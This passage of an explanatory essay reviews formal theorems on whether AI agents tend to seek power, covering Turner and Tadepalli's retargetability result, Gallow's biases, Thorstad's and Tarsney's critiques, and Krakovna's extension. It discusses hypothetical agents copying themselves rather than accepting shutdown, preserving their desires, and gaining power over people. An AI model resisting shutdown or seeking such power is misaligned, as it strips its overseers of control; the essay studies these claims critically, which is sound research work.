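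Chance causes another problem. In a modified example, one exit from the room behind the second door leads to B or C on a coin flip, and the other leads to D or E on a coin flip. The rewards 0, 1, 90, 98 and 100 can be assigned to the five outcomes in 120 ways. The first door, which leads to A for certain, is optimal in 64 cases and the second in 56, although the second leads to more outcomes and more power. The theorem's condition fails here because no exit guarantees a single outcome in the way that the first door guarantees A, so the example doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorems allow chance, but the symmetry they require is harder to find when the agent can't fully control where it ends up.

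The largest gap is between having options and having power over people. The model contains only one decision-maker, so nobody loses anything when the agent enters the room. The agent also doesn't keep collecting options, since once inside it picks B or C and stays there. To conclude from this result that humanity is in danger, one has to assume that the agent's extra options come at people's expense and that it can take them despite resistance.

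### Agents that don't optimise

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removed the assumption of optimality. It considers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a utility function, and returns a choice. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if a suitable change to the setting switches its choice from A to B. One example procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Five of the six settings lead to B, although the procedure optimises nothing. A "stubborn" procedure that always chooses A is not retargetable.

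In the two-door example, suppose some setting makes the procedure choose A. Swapping the roles of A and B in that setting makes it choose B, and swapping A and C makes it choose C. So every setting that leads through the first door has two counterparts that lead through the second, and at least two thirds of the settings in such a family favour the second door.

This covers agents that accept any outcome above some threshold, agents that merely choose better outcomes more often, and even an agent that seeks the worst outcome by its own utility function. Someone who picks A, B or C by rolling a die also goes through the second door two thirds of the time. The 2/3 comes from the number of outcomes behind each door, not from the agent's intelligence or ambition. The theorem is therefore very general, but a tendency to end up in the larger set is no sign that an agent values power.

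The extension no longer requires optimal policies or an agent that sees the full state of its environment. Turner and Tadepalli also used it to reason about what trained agents would do in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. But it still shows only that a majority of settings lead to power-seeking, not how likely a developer is to choose one of them. For a language model, the setting might be the whole training process. Exchanging the roles of "accepts shutdown" and "copies itself to another computer" would then mean exchanging them throughout the training data and rewards, which no developer is likely to do. The paper also keeps the earlier definition of power as having more options, so it doesn't show that an agent with more options would have control over people.

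### How strong a claim the danger requires

Philosophers have pressed this last point. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) challenges the use of such theorems to support the claim that AI agents may disempower humanity. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes that strong version.

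Ordinary life illustrates the difference between the weak and strong versions. Money helps with most goals, and most people would rather have more of it, but very few try to take over a country. For most people, the attempt would demand too much and probably fail, and they can get what they want without it. A theorem that compares two doors supports the weak version, that some extra options are useful for many goals. The argument for catastrophe requires the strong version, that for many of the goals AI systems might actually have, the best plan involves taking so much power that people lose control.

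Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, approached the thesis through decision theory, asking what a rational agent would tend to choose if its basic desires were random. Gallow found three biases:

- The agent tends to leave less up to chance.
- It tends to preserve its current desires.
- It tends to prefer choices that give it more choices later.

To see the first bias, suppose an agent has ten options. Nine each lead to a guaranteed outcome, and the tenth is a coin flip between two others. If the agent values all eleven outcomes at random between 0 and 1, the coin flip is best only 3.6% of the time, not 10%, because an average of two values is rarely high enough to beat the best of nine. The second bias arises because an agent whose desires change may later choose something that it now ranks low.

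The third bias agrees with the result of Turner and colleagues, though Gallow reached it by a different argument. This bias can conflict with the first, as the example of the room with the coin flips showed. Gallow found no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources or self-improvement, and concluded that the three biases support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

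### What remains of the argument

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. Through a formal analysis, Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but also reasons why it may predict little. One is that we often can't tell which of two options gives more power without knowing what the agent wants, as when one door leads to B or C and another to D or E.

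Tarsney expects the claim to predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. In the example of the doors, suppose one door leads to a room from which the agent can reach every outcome. Going through that door is then at least as good as any alternative for every possible goal, apart from what the agent loses by taking the detour. There is no need to decide how to count outcomes, because no other door is better for any goal. This is the best version of the argument, but it applies only to a system that would lose little by taking the detour and is likely to succeed. Whether future systems will be in that position depends on their abilities and on how well people defend themselves, which the theorems don't address.

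Turner has become more critical of the original theorems than some of their defenders. In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the LessWrong post that had presented the theorems to a wider audience. Turner called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", and warned that it could harm readers' intuitions. Turner has also called thousands of hours of work on such theorems misdirected.

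The reason is that the theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal, and Turner thinks trained systems may not work that way. A training algorithm uses rewards to adjust a network's parameters, and the resulting network need not value reward or even represent it. Similarly, a dog trained to fetch with biscuits may learn to enjoy fetching itself. Turner still considers the 2022 paper more realistic, and thinks its results are informative about systems that choose actions based on their outcomes, such as how many diamonds each action produces.

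Victoria Krakovna has extended the theorems towards trained agents by considering situations outside the training data. She assumes that the agent has learned some goal that fits the rewards it received. If the agent never encountered A, B or C in training, its goal could assign them any values and fit those rewards equally well. If the agent is equally likely to have learned each of these possible goals, the second door is again optimal with probability 2/3.

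This removes the assumption that developers choose rewards at random, but replaces it with the assumption that networks generalise at random, which they don't. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about shutdown, obedience and ambition before anyone gives it a task, and this could make a goal that involves keeping control more or less likely than an even count suggests. Researchers could test the counting argument by giving models unfamiliar choices and varying how many outcomes each option leaves open. If a model's choices don't follow the number of outcomes, the permutations are a poor guide to what it has learned.
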